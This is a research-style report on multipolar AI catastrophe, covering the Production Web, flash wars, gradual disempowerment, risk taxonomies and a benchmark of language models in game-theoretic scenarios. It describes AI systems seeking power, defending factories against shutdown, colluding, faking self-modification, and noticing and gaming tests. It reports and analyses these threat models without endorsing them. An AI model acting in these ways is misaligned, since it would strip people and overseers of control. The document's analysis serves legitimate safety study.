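Greater wealth would not fully protect them. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about land implies that people whose share has fallen to 1% could buy only a hundredth as much land as before. A loss of a third would be much easier to survive.

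The speed of this process depends on how fast the economy grows. At 4.3% a year, the ordinary rate in Hanson's model, 10,000-fold growth takes about 220 years. At the 45% he calculated for an economy with machine workers, it takes about 25 years, so someone who saves 50% could lose 99% of their share within a working lifetime.

Christiano did not expect people to need such low saving rates, because the cost of looking after them would become tiny compared with their income. If people now live on 75% of their income, then after it grows a hundredfold they could keep the same standard of living on 0.75% of it and invest the rest. He added that taxes usually move much more wealth from high savers to low savers than the difference between saving rates of 99% and 95%. Competition between countries might push taxes down, but he expected that to be slower still.

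He also cited an earlier essay by Carl Shulman, which argued that spreading happiness through space would be little harder than spreading at all. People who care about the distant future can invest almost as much now as someone who wants only power, and later use the returns for what they value. If that is right, Bostrom's and Alexander's fear that competition will eliminate everything enjoyable depends on enjoyable things using a lot of the resources needed to compete.

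All these calculations depend on people keeping what they own. Christiano thought the greater danger was that they would not, because one group might seize resources in space or start a war against another that saved less. This would still be a failure to cooperate, but treaties and secure property rights would remedy it better than a general reduction in competitive pressure.

### A culture that stops caring about people

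Critch agreed that supporting humans would cost very little in the long run, but disagreed about the early years, when several groups are competing to build and use powerful AI. The savings figures are consistent with this, since the cost of supporting people is largest before the economy has grown.

He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a subculture starts to put efficient business above everything else. It automates whole companies and makes A more productive, until A begins to threaten B. By then A's leaders can no longer stop the subculture, and B lets a similar one develop in order to keep up. Each step is too small to make the leaders of A and B agree on limits. Eventually the people who promoted the change lose control too.

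Christiano asked why the subculture would win. Its members invest more, but the savings calculation suggests that this advantage is small. Critch answered that others would invest in the subculture's companies or copy their methods because this would be the easiest way to gain influence. Christiano replied that this assumes the companies are already ahead.

How soon the subculture catches up depends heavily on how much faster it grows. Suppose it starts with 1% of the economy. If it grows twice as fast as the rest, it catches up when the rest has grown 99-fold. If it grows 50% faster, the rest will have grown about 9,800-fold by then, and if it grows only 10% faster, roughly 10^20-fold.

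If a company spent a few per cent of its income on people, its rivals could not grow twice as fast as a result. They might if the company had people approve every decision, because people are much slower than software. But a company that could trust its software would not have to choose between speed and supervision, so Christiano thought that any large competitive disadvantage from serving people would probably come from poor alignment. Critch expected the burden of coordination to be large as well.

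Critch's other explanation was that the companies devoted to production would cooperate better with each other than the cultures around them did. He drew on Wei Dai's idea that groups with uniform values have an advantage because they waste less effort on negotiation. For example, a laboratory might share its research freely with a partner that has the same goals but withhold it from one that does not.

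Christiano did not see why this would apply to companies that compete for profit. An American manufacturer that gave its best ideas to Chinese rivals would lose business, even if all of them loved production. Critch pointed out that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained, but companies that care about people could make the same agreement.

Critch's more promising suggestion was that some goals are easier to bargain over than others. Two companies can write a contract for a million tons of steel and count the deliveries. A contract to safeguard human values would be much harder to write or enforce. Automated companies might therefore reach many agreements that increase production and few that protect people, though each would prefer both. Critch did not show that this effect would be strong enough to cause extinction, but the argument does not depend on production-minded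 companies being unusually generous to each other.

### Could a few governments stop it?

Shulman thought good alignment would prevent these stories because the most powerful governments would step in. They regulate companies, and sometimes invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI systems did not blatantly lie about an approaching catastrophe, the leaders would learn that they were going to die along with everyone else.

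Within each country, AI advisers could help the government stop a company that tried to overthrow it. Between countries, only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they would be powerful enough to accept a large economic sacrifice and still stay ahead of everyone else. Shulman compared their motives to those that have kept nuclear powers from destroying each other. He expected these governments' motives to be much stronger than those for limiting climate change, where each country bears only part of the harm it causes.

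The small number of governments matters. Another reader had imagined two AI systems that give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources, and that ruin the Earth by competing. This would be a strange mistake for only two systems to make. If either could ruin the Earth alone, each would be risking 90% of what it valued to gain at most another 5%, so each would do best to hold back as long as the other did. They would ruin the Earth only if each expected the other to.

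With a hundred systems, each might do only a hundredth of the damage. If competing ruthlessly multiplied a system's share of resources more than tenfold, the gain would outweigh its part of the harm. Mostly aligned systems could then be trapped like Alexander's fish farmers. Governments that can restrain all the competitors bring the situation closer to that of a single system.

Shulman acknowledged an exception, which was that AI might allow small companies and countries to match the great powers, or to build weapons of mass destruction, before anyone could stop them. He also thought it possible but unlikely that the United States and China would destroy the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with honest advisers. He agreed with Critch that competition would be the main reason for giving dangerous systems too much freedom, but disagreed about the remedy because he thought reasonably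 effective alignment would remove most of the risk.

Critch doubted that leaders would act in time, because the subculture in his example grows too gradually to alarm them. But an honest adviser should be able to warn them about a gradual process. A more serious difficulty is that Shulman's leaders act to save their own lives. They would have much less reason to intervene if ordinary people lost their influence while the leaders remained rich and safe.

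### A war that nobody's AI wanted

In a forum comment collected in *All of JesseClifton's Comments + Replies*, Jesse Clifton offers a version of Critch's Flash War that seems to involve neither misaligned goals nor reckless leaders. Two governments hand most of their military decisions to AI systems that they wrongly believe are very good at making them. Trying to help, the systems sincerely advise their governments to commit to immediate retaliation. Both governments agree because they do not think this will lead to disaster. Something then triggers the commitments, and the war moves too quickly for people to stop it.

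In this version, everyone tries to do the right thing for their own side, and the disaster comes from systems that bargain badly and are uncertain how determined the other side is. Shulman found it hard to believe that governments would give such incompetent systems complete and irreversible control. He expected an AI powerful enough to run a war without human direction to be at least decent at predicting one. Bargaining might still fail, but the AI should have told its government how likely that was.

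Clifton was less confident about this. Leaders might assume that a system that outperforms people in many fields must also be good at handling conflict. Competition could make them deploy it before testing it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. Even if leaders could take back control during a war, they might be afraid to, because slower human decisions could put them at a disadvantage.

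He also argued that governments might recognize a system's weaknesses only because researchers had already studied cooperation between AI systems. Recognizing those weaknesses would require, for instance, realistic simulations of conflict and ways to examine how one system reasons about another. If he is right, Shulman's well-informed leaders would depend partly on the kind of research that Critch wanted.

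This is a better example of a catastrophe without misalignment than the Production Web. It would still look much like an accident, since the systems fail at a task their governments trusted them to do. It also requires an unusual combination of abilities, in which the systems are good enough to win control of an arsenal but unable to see what their own commitments might lead to. How likely this combination is depends heavily on whether aligned AI systems would learn to bargain well on their own.

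### One misaligned system or many

A catastrophe can count as misalignment whether one AI system causes it or many do. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers AI systems that can plan, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or military strategy. In the catastrophe he examines, some of these systems seek power in ways that people did not intend, because of problems with their objectives, and together permanently disempower nearly all of humanity.

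A single, very capable system could do this, but so could a large number of smaller failures. Carlsmith puts less emphasis than some earlier writers on one actor taking over the world, and he discusses competition as a reason why people might deploy dangerous systems. A world can therefore have many companies, many AI systems and intense competition, and still end in a catastrophe that he would attribute to misalignment. (In a 2025 talk, he took up the related question of whether goodness can compete.)

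He also distinguishes these catastrophes from ordinary technological accidents. Nuclear contamination can spread and be hard to clean up, but no one is working to stop the cleanup. The Production Web contains both kinds of harm. The pollution could be a side effect, but companies that defend their factories against people who want to shut them down are holding on to power. If their owners never intended this, the story fits Carlsmith's definition even though no single company is to blame.

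Clifton's war is harder to describe as a failure of alignment, because neither side's AI seeks power against its own government's wishes. The same is true of Critch's subculture, at least at first, since he says that its technology is aligned with its members. The members have stopped caring whether humanity survives. Better alignment would only make their machines carry out their wishes more reliably, so somebody else would have to stop them.

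## The objection that the category is too broad

Carlsmith would blame misalignment for some disasters that Critch would call multipolar failures. A critic could take this as a sign that Critch's category is too broad to be useful. The critic could argue that competition contributes to almost every AI disaster, that the category overlaps with older ones, or that no observation could count against it.

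Much of this debate has been about the related idea of structural risk, meaning risk that arises from the situation actors are in. Zwetsloot and Dafoe introduced the idea in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) because analysts had been dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents. Both labels draw attention to the last step before the harm, such as the person who misused a system or the system that failed, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back in the chain of causes.

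One of their examples is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced European governments to mobilize their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped start the First World War. Historians still argue about this, but if it is true, the railways did great harm while working as intended. AI could have a similar effect by making nuclear missiles easier to find. A country that feared losing its missiles might fire first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

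They also discuss a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Investigators found that the car's vision system, which commentators had first blamed, detected the victim early enough for the car to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the project.

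### A cause of almost everything

After almost any disaster, people can ask why somebody took the risk, and competition will often be part of the answer. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a 2022 forum post written with Jess Whittlestone, concludes that structure is mainly a way of looking at risks. If any risk can have structural causes, it makes little sense to ask what proportion of existential risk is structural, or how much priority "structural risk" deserves. The post recommends asking instead how much changing the incentives would reduce a particular risk.

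David Krueger, who wrote ARCHES with Critch, accepts that the category is broad. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023), he writes that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, "like climate change". He points out that even Eliezer Yudkowsky's stories of doom involve races and teams that cut corners on safety. But if the label fits Yudkowsky's stories as well as Critch's, it does little to distinguish them.

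Requiring more than one AI system does not narrow the category much either. In *Clarifying AI X-risk* (2022), Zachary Kenton, Rohin Shah and six colleagues at DeepMind expect multiple AI systems in every realistic scenario.

Defenders can reply that a common cause is worth naming if acting on it would prevent many different disasters. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare the situation to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than who set it off. The comparison works better when many developers could cause a disaster. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 30% chance of causing one. The chance of at least one disaster is 97%, and if one developer stops, it falls only to 96%. If a change in incentives cuts each developer's risk to 3%, the chance falls to 26%. With only two developers, one of them stopping would lower it from 51% to 30%, so individual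 restraint would matter much more.

Reducing competition could help prevent several kinds of disaster, which is a good reason to work on it, but this does not make competition a separate kind of disaster. Alcohol contributes to car crashes, drownings and fights, and a government can reduce all three by taxing it. The tax makes sense without classifying alcohol as a separate kind of harm. Identifying alcohol as a shared cause is useful because people can reduce its use, whereas they cannot reduce gravity, which contributes to every fall.

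Competition is harder to reduce than drinking. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that new norms or institutions would require a common definition of the problem, agreement on where to draw the lines, the technical means to monitor them and the political means to punish violations. Legislatures and courts can supply some of this within a country, but there is no authority above countries to do the same between them.

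Breadth can also lead researchers to set the subject aside. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) leave structural risks out of Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI, partly because a developer cannot easily change norms and institutions. They call these risks "a much bigger category" than accidental mistakes, and say that each one often needs its own approach. They still expect some of their technical work to help. For example, if developers learn to train systems towards any chosen target, regulators could require systems to meet standards that are hard to write down precisely.

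### Overlap with accident, misuse and misalignment

Critch grants that the Flash War, in which a false alarm sets off automatic retaliation, could also be called an accident. *Clarifications* says much the same about the Uber crash. It also describes researchers releasing language models to improve their reputations and other people then using them to spread misinformation, which is misuse with a structural cause.

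In the discussion under the post, one of its authors later became more sceptical, arguing that things go wrong through malice, incompetence or incentives, and often through all three. One could classify each disaster by what mostly caused it, but the author thought it unclear what "mostly" would mean and found such classification unnecessary and confusing.

But the boundaries of the older categories are unclear too. In a talk called *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo suggests that researchers should drop even the distinction between misuse and misalignment. Krueger objects to dividing existential risk into accidents and misuse, because "accident" implies that nobody could have seen the disaster coming and "misuse" implies that somebody intended harm. Neither term describes a developer who knowingly accepts some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. The law has terms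 for conduct between these two, such as recklessness, when somebody knows there is a chance of harm, and negligence, when they should have known.

Shah defended the word "accident" in the comments on Krueger's post. He wrote that people call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" can sound as though nobody did anything wrong. Krueger thought this was a good point but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think developers only needed to be more careful, when their incentives would keep pushing them to be less careful.

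Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, offered a case that seems to be neither an accident nor misuse. The generals of two countries at war each tell their own AGI to help them win, even if it has to kill bystanders as well as people on the other side. Both systems follow their orders, and between them they kill everyone.

Byrnes added the generals after Krueger questioned a briefer version of the case. Krueger thought it would be odd to say that the designers of the two systems had intended to wipe out humanity. Christiano could add that generals who want to live would not want a system to follow a plan likely to get them killed. But each system might be giving its side the best chance available, given what the other is doing. In that case, aligning the systems more closely with their generals would not help, but a truce would.

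The boundary with misalignment can be hard to find even when the systems are not in conflict. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) describes "accidental steering", in which several systems together push their surroundings into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In a simple version, each system acts to raise a measurement that stands in for its real goal. The measurement is a good guide up to some threshold, beyond which raising it does harm, and the systems can cross that threshold only through their combined effects.

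Suppose ten farms each have a program that pumps 15 units of groundwater a day, and the wells turn salty if the total exceeds 100. Each program would pass a test on its own, since 15 units do no harm and more water means a better harvest. With all ten running, the total is 150 and the crops die. Switching off one program still leaves 135, and four have to stop to bring the total below 100.

One could say that the programs are misaligned, because they maximize water when the farmers want crops, and also that the farmers failed to agree on a limit. Manheim considers the problem related to the failures that occur when a single system pursues an imperfect measure of its goal. He says that such multi-agent failures are already happening, largely unnoticed, but he accepts the arguments that a single dominant AI is a more important source of existential risk.

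### What would count against it?

The objection that the idea is unfalsifiable applies most clearly to vague versions of it. *What we're missing*, a forum post on structural risk, argues that it is prudent to assume advanced AI will bring unforeseen and possibly catastrophic structural risks, even if people design and use it safely. Nobody can check for risks they haven't foreseen, and a long period without disaster would not show that there were none.

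Ben Garfinkel made a point on the EA Forum that supports this complaint. He noted that people who work on existential risk tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyze. When they first hear of a possible threat, they may reasonably give it something like a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by default. If the threat is poorly understood, they could keep that estimate simply because nobody has learned enough to lower it. He was not writing about multipolar failure in particular, but his point applies to it.

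Defenders can answer by making narrower claims, some of which people could test:

- If competition makes developers cut safety, they should test their systems less when a rival gets closer. If testing times and safety budgets stayed the same, this would count against the claim.
- If a process really is robust and agent-agnostic, replacing one participant should make little difference. A large company that kept people in charge for years without losing ground to automated rivals would be evidence that the process is weaker than Critch thinks.
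- If institutions look after people because they need them, people should lose influence as AI replaces their work. If AI did most paid work for decades while governments stayed just as responsive to citizens, Kulveit and colleagues' argument would be in trouble.

That last test would take a long time. In Kulveit and colleagues' model, wages rise before they collapse, so the researchers could dismiss several good decades as the early phase. They would need to say in advance how many good years would change their minds.

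Researchers can't safely test the final step to extinction, but they can't safely test a takeover by a misaligned AI either. In both cases, they can only test the steps that are supposed to lead to the catastrophe.

### How published classifications sort the same cases

Zwetsloot and Dafoe presented structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accident. *Clarifications* keeps that view but distinguishes two groups of risks within it. The first is AI risks with structural causes, such as the Uber crash. The second is dangers that need not involve AI directly but that AI makes more likely, such as a nuclear war that begins because AI made missiles easier to find. Both groups can overlap with misuse and accidents, and *Clarifications* notes that any category defined by the importance of its structural causes would have vague boundaries.

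Kenton and colleagues sort scenarios by technical cause and by path to catastrophe. The technical cause can be bad feedback during training, or a system that learns the wrong goal and competently pursues it in new situations. Catastrophe comes either from a misaligned system that seeks power or from complicated interactions among systems that people depend on and cannot easily stop.

Their companion post, *Threat Model Literature Review*, places the Production Web under bad feedback and interacting systems. It finds the story plausible because society already has similar problems, such as those with fossil fuel companies. The commenters replied that aligning each system with its user would be enough, and the post lists this as a weakness of the story.

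This classification cannot settle whether aligned systems could cause a catastrophe, because Kenton and colleagues set out to review scenarios involving misaligned AI. They excluded disasters caused mainly by people's poor decisions about how to use AI, and they say they had done little analysis of interacting systems.

The MIT AI Risk Repository divides multipolar coordination failure between two categories, competitive dynamics and multi-agent risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 272 experts using the repository's 24 categories, defines competitive dynamics as a race among developers or states that makes the release of unsafe systems more likely. An unsafe system released in a hurry could therefore also belong under dangerous capabilities or misalignment. The repository's compilers put each risk under the most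 relevant heading, but they did not claim that the headings were mutually exclusive.

The overlap matters when people add up probabilities. The experts' average estimates were a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities by 2030 and a 16.6% chance from competitive dynamics, if governments and companies make no further effort to reduce the risks. Catastrophic harm here means, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction. Adding the two figures to get 38.1% would count some outcomes twice, because one hurried release could be an example of both risks. Saeri and colleagues warn that such outcomes are probably correlated, and they did not ask for a combined estimate.

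Shah and colleagues divide risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, and say these areas can overlap. They call a harm structural if it arises among several people, organizations or AI systems and would not have been prevented by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls. They would count most failures of multi-multi delegation as structural.

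A much narrower definition comes from Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, who focus on what can go wrong when advanced AI systems interact. They name three ways for such a group to fail:

- **Miscoordination**: systems with the same goal fail to cooperate, as when two rescue drones search the same building and leave another unsearched.
- **Conflict**: systems with different goals fail to cooperate, as when two automated negotiators both hold out for too much and lose a deal that both sides wanted.
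- **Collusion**: systems cooperate when people do not want them to, as when the pricing programs of rival shops keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues say that aligning each system with its user is not enough to prevent conflict if the users' interests diverge. They also identify seven conditions that make failure more likely, including private information, difficulty making believable commitments, and selection for undesirable behaviour. These conditions can overlap, but the failures are easier to tell apart because they differ in whether the systems share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

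Two cases show how the definitions differ. In one, a hurried developer releases a misaligned system. In the other, obedient systems kill everyone in a war, as in Byrnes's example.

| Classification | Hurried release of a misaligned system | War between obedient systems |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse, accident, structure (2019) | Accident with a structural cause | Structure |
| DeepMind's two paths to catastrophe (2022) | Misaligned power-seeking | Out of scope |
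| MIT AI Risk Repository | Competitive dynamics or misalignment | Multi-agent risks or weapons |
| DeepMind's four risk areas (2025) | Misalignment, perhaps with a structural cause | Structural risk |
| Miscoordination, conflict, collusion (2025) | Mostly out of scope | Conflict |

Nearly every row describes the hurried release differently, while most of the classifications that cover the war treat it as a problem among several actors. But the narrow definition mostly leaves out the race among human developers, which is what many people who worry about competition have in mind.

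### Two questions to ask of each case

The number of actors and the alignment of their systems can vary independently. A single actor may have a misaligned system that takes over, or an obedient one that makes its owner a dictator. Many actors may have misaligned systems, as in the original Production Web. Only a catastrophe with many actors and aligned systems is clearly distinct from both misalignment and the dangers of a single power.

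This suggests a test, which is this report's own construction and not one that any of these writers proposed. It asks two questions about each case:

1. Would perfect single-single alignment alone have prevented the catastrophe? This means that every AI system does what its owner wants.
2. Would perfect coordination alone have prevented it? This means that everyone affected can make and enforce any agreement that all of them would prefer. It does not give them new knowledge or new goals.

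Coordination has to include everyone affected. A pact among developers alone could leave harm to outsiders unaddressed, and shops that collude are coordinating at their customers' expense.

| Case | Would alignment alone prevent it? | Would coordination alone prevent it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone misaligned system | Yes | No, if nobody sees the danger | Misalignment |
| A race that produces one | Yes | Probably, if developers use the extra time to make it safe | Joint causes |
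| The Production Web | Probably, though Critch disagrees | Yes, if people act early enough | Joint causes, if alignment would work |
| The Flash War | No, if the alarm is an honest error | Yes | Coordination failure set off by an accident |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disputed | Probably, while people still have power | Distinct, if alignment would not work |

Whether the Flash War belongs in a separate category depends on what counts as alignment. A system can have exactly the goals its government intends and still misidentify a flock of birds as a missile. Perfect alignment would not prevent that error, but a perfectly reliable detector would, so reliability is a third remedy that the test leaves out. Byrnes's war is a cleaner example of a separate category because nothing malfunctions, though nobody knows how likely such a war is.

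How to classify the Production Web depends on which version of Critch's account is meant. In the 2021 story, aligning the software with the companies' owners would probably be enough to prevent the catastrophe. It would not be enough in his 2024 account of industrial dehumanization, because some owners accept the end of humanity. There might also be no agreement that those owners and everyone else would prefer. If so, the case looks more like misuse than a failure to coordinate.

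Gradual disempowerment is the most important disputed case. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose their influence even if every system obeyed its owner, whereas Christiano would expect obedient systems to warn their owners and protect them. But a system that serves its owner has no particular reason to protect the many people who own little or no capital. Perfect coordination could help because a more productive economy might let owners keep most of their gains while leaving everyone else secure. Any such agreement would have to come early, while people still had something to bargain with.

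The test also shows why Shah and colleagues' definition can give a different result. Aligning one company's software would not stop the Production Web, because its rivals would carry on, so the case is structural by that definition. But aligning every company's software might stop it, so people can agree that the problem is structural and still disagree about whether alignment research would solve it.

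### When either remedy would be enough

After reading Critch's Production Web and Christiano's story of failing oversight, Shah said the two stories described quite similar events. Critch treated the problem mainly as a coordination failure, and Christiano mainly as an alignment failure. Shah thought that removing either failure, or making it much less severe, would make the stories implausible.

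A disaster that requires both misalignment and coordination failure has joint causes, much as a fire needs both fuel and oxygen. Suppose there is a 40% chance that AI systems will be badly misaligned and, independently, a 50% chance that competition will push people to rely on them anyway. If disaster follows only when both happen, its chance is 20%. Either perfect alignment or perfect coordination would remove all 20 percentage points, so it would be a mistake to assign 10 points to each, and there is no good way to say what proportion of the risk is structural.

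Halving either probability would cut the chance of disaster to 10%, and halving both would cut it to 5%. In practice the two are not independent. Developers in a hurry have less time for alignment research, so slowing the race could reduce both. As in the game about check-ins, companies could also respond to better alignment by supervising their systems less.

The choice between working on alignment and coordination therefore depends on which failure is easier to reduce. Shah guessed that an additional technical researcher at the time would do more good working on alignment. He thought the difference was small compared with the effect of choosing the subject that interested the researcher more.

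## How AI systems behave when they compete or bargain for their users

Commenting in 2021 on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Vanessa Kosoy suggested that aligned AI systems might arrange cooperation themselves, so people might not have to choose between alignment and coordination. If each system did what its user wanted, users could ask their systems to design more cooperative ones. She thought it plausible that solving single-single alignment would solve most of the remaining problems, but she wanted more research on the question.

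Another commenter applied this to the automated chief executives in the Production Web. Each could warn its board where the acceleration was leading, propose an agreement to prevent that outcome, and approach the other companies, whose chief executives would be reaching the same conclusion. Carl Shulman added that much of the technical research on cooperation between AI systems could wait, because aligned systems could do it once they were capable enough.

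Kosoy also thought uncooperative systems would have a reason to change themselves. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, each gets 3 if both are careful and 1 if both go fast. An AI system acting for one of them might rewrite itself to be careful whenever it can confirm that the other system has made the same change, and to go fast otherwise. Even a small chance that the other has changed would be enough reason to do this. If the chance is 5%, the system's expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.1, and it never gets less than 1.

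### Why it may not work

That calculation assumes each system can check what the other has done. If it can't, a rival might only pretend to have changed. Against a genuine cooperator, a pretender gets 4 if the trick works and 1 if it fails, while an honest partner gets 3. Pretending is therefore the better choice if it works more than two-thirds of the time. Developers have commercial and military reasons to keep the workings of their models secret, which makes pretending easier. Two rivals could build a third system together to enforce their agreement, but each would have to be sure the other had not tampered with it.

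Private information can also prevent a deal between two loyal and competent systems. Suppose the systems representing users A and B are negotiating over something worth 100 to each user. If the talks fail, the users will fight over it and destroy 20 of its value. A fight would leave B with 60 and A with 20 if B is strong, and the reverse if B is weak. Only B's system knows whether B is strong, and A's system can make only one offer.

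If A's system offers 60, B accepts whether it is weak or strong, and A keeps 40. If the system offers 20, a weak B accepts and A keeps 80, but a strong B fights and A ends up with 20. When both types are equally likely, the low offer gives A 50 on average, which is more than 40. A loyal system therefore makes the low offer, and the users fight half the time, although a deal would have saved 20.

An accurate forecast, which Shulman expected aligned systems to provide, would not prevent this. A's system could warn its user of a 50% chance of a fight, and the user would still want it to make the low offer. But the example explains costly disputes better than it explains extinction. If a fight would destroy both sides, even a strong B would rather take the 20.

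*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post, considers a world in which more and more people control an AGI that obeys them. The first to use theirs without restraint would probably win, so the situation resembles a prisoner's dilemma played only once, by a growing number of players. The post compares this to the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far with only nine participants. It expresses some hope that the systems will find better ways to cooperate, and suggests that a small group of owners with similar values might act together to end the danger.

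The risk that someone breaks the peace rises with the number of participants. If each has an independent 1% chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 9% a year with nine participants and 63% with a hundred.

Shulman thought that the more important coordination problems would come earlier, among the people developing AI. Systems good enough to negotiate a lasting peace can't help with a race that takes place before they exist. There is also a case for developers to agree on how their systems will bargain before those systems are running, since each system may then be able to work out which rules favour its own user and hold out for them.

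Critch's worry that AI systems would agree more easily on simple goals than on human values applies here too. One commenter asked what kind of training would produce a system that could bargain over only the easily measured parts of its goals, and Critch did not answer in detail. If the difficulty is that nobody can verify whether a rival is protecting human values, better ways of measuring the results might remove it, but better training would not.

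Finally, a system may not be free to give its user all the help they need, because companies and governments also limit what AI systems do. For example, a law-abiding assistant could tell people that they were losing influence over their government and then refuse to help them organize against it.

### Two systems that care mostly about people

Another commenter imagines a harder case for Kosoy, in which two systems give a weight of 0.9 to human values and 0.1 to control of resources. Their training has taught them to play Nash equilibria against other powerful systems, and in the only equilibrium, they compete ruthlessly and make the Earth uninhabitable.

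Whether this can happen depends on how the systems count resources. Assume that human values score 1 if the Earth stays habitable and 0 if it doesn't, and that either system can make it uninhabitable alone. If resources are counted as a share of a fixed total, each system has half when both hold back, so each scores 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. The systems might instead count the amount they control, which could grow as they covered the planet with factories. In the last row below, a system that competes alone ends up with ten units, and two that compete get five each.

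| One system's choice | Score if the other holds back | Score if the other competes |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0.95 | 0 |
| Compete, counting its share | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Compete, counting the amount | 1.00 | 0.50 |

With shares, the game is a stag hunt. A system does better to hold back as long as it thinks there is more than about a 5.6% chance that the other will too. Competing would be the only equilibrium only if it did very little harm, because a system gains at most 0.05 by competing. Two such systems could then destroy about 11% of human welfare, which would be bad but far from a total loss.

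With amounts, each side does better by competing, whatever the other does, and the result is the ruin that the commenter described. Even a weight of 0.1 can outweigh everything else if the quantity it multiplies has no limit.

The commenter then replied that other people in the discussion seemed to have in mind systems that plan around what their users would approve of. A system like that would play the ruinous equilibrium only if it expected its user to approve, and no user would. Its skill at bargaining would come from its general understanding of what people want, so that skill should improve as the system became more capable. The commenter also thought systems that bargained badly would be worse at acquiring resources, since they might cripple each other in an early fight.

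This reply is convincing if the 0.1 is a flaw left over from training. A user who cares only whether people survive gains nothing when the system competes, so a loyal system would hold back. The reply is less convincing if users want control of resources, as rival governments often do. Each government's loyal system would then face the scores in the table and would compete in the last row.

### Language models in standard games

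*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang et al., 2026) tests how existing models behave in such situations, using 1,535 short scenarios drawn from entries in the MIT AI Risk Repository. Each scenario is built on one of six standard games from game theory. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to accept limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state makes the same choice. Grok 4.1 Fast chose to speed up deployment, and Claude Opus 4.5 chose to accept limits.

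Fifteen models, mostly from 2025, each made the choices for both sides of the scenarios separately, with no communication between the sides. Averaged over the models, the two choices led to the outcome with the highest total payoff 61% of the time.

| Game | What makes it hard | Scenarios | Best outcome reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by not cooperating | 490 | 47% |
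| Chicken | Each wants the other to back down, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays only if both do it | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both must pick the same option | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both must pick the same option but prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | Nothing, included as a check | 28 | 100% |

The average hides very large differences between models:

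| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | All games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 85% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 26% | 46% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 20% | 35% |

More capable models did not reliably do better. GPT-4o (76% overall) and Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model (72%), both outscored the much newer GPT-5.2. This is only weak evidence that cooperation does not improve automatically as systems become more capable, because the models had no chance to negotiate.

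Another weakness of the scenarios is that GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, matched risks to games, wrote the scenarios and judged their quality. Two people checked 30 of them and agreed on the type of game in 26. Cobben and colleagues also searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they recognized a test and changed their behaviour to pass it. They found such signs in only 0.34% of the samples, but a model may not write down everything that affects its choice.

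The models reached the best outcome about 11 percentage points less often when the stories included numerical payoffs. In prisoner's dilemmas with only the numbers and no story, they chose the selfish equilibrium 91% of the time. An AI system that negotiates for a company may well see the payoffs, so its behaviour could be closer to that in the numbers-only games than to the more cooperative behaviour in the stories.

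Cobben and colleagues also examined 12,255 pieces of written reasoning from four of the models. References to maximizing one's own payoff were 27 points more common when the outcome was bad, and references to the total benefit were 21 points more common when it was good. This pattern follows partly from the rules of the games, because a player who maximizes its own payoff in a prisoner's dilemma will refuse to cooperate.

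### What happens when models can make agreements

Six of the models also played with help from one of five arrangements, such as an exchange of messages, a binding contract, or a trusted mediator who privately recommends a move to each side. The mediator worked best, raising the share of good outcomes from 62% to 93%. Contracts raised it by only 3 percentage points on average.

In Chicken, contracts and messages made things worse. Both sides refused to back down in 6% of cases without them, 26% with messages and 38% with contracts. Models on both sides often decided to press ahead when they learned that the other would back down. A commitment to be careful helps in a stag hunt because each side wants to match the other, but in Chicken it can encourage the other side to take advantage.

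The mediator's success gives Kosoy's argument some support, since aligned systems might design something like it. But the researchers created each arrangement by describing it in the prompt, so the models only had to accept that the mediator was trustworthy, while rival governments would have to build one and agree that it was trustworthy.

### Whose side is a cooperative model on?

A high score in the prisoner's dilemma does not show that a model serves its user well. In the weapons scenario, the minister's country does better by accelerating, no matter what the rival does. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the option that would be best if both sides took it, at the risk of leaving the minister with the worst outcome. With Grok 4.1 Fast as its counterpart, that outcome would probably have been common. Cobben and colleagues found that pairing different models lowered the share of good outcomes by 6 points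 on average, and that the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

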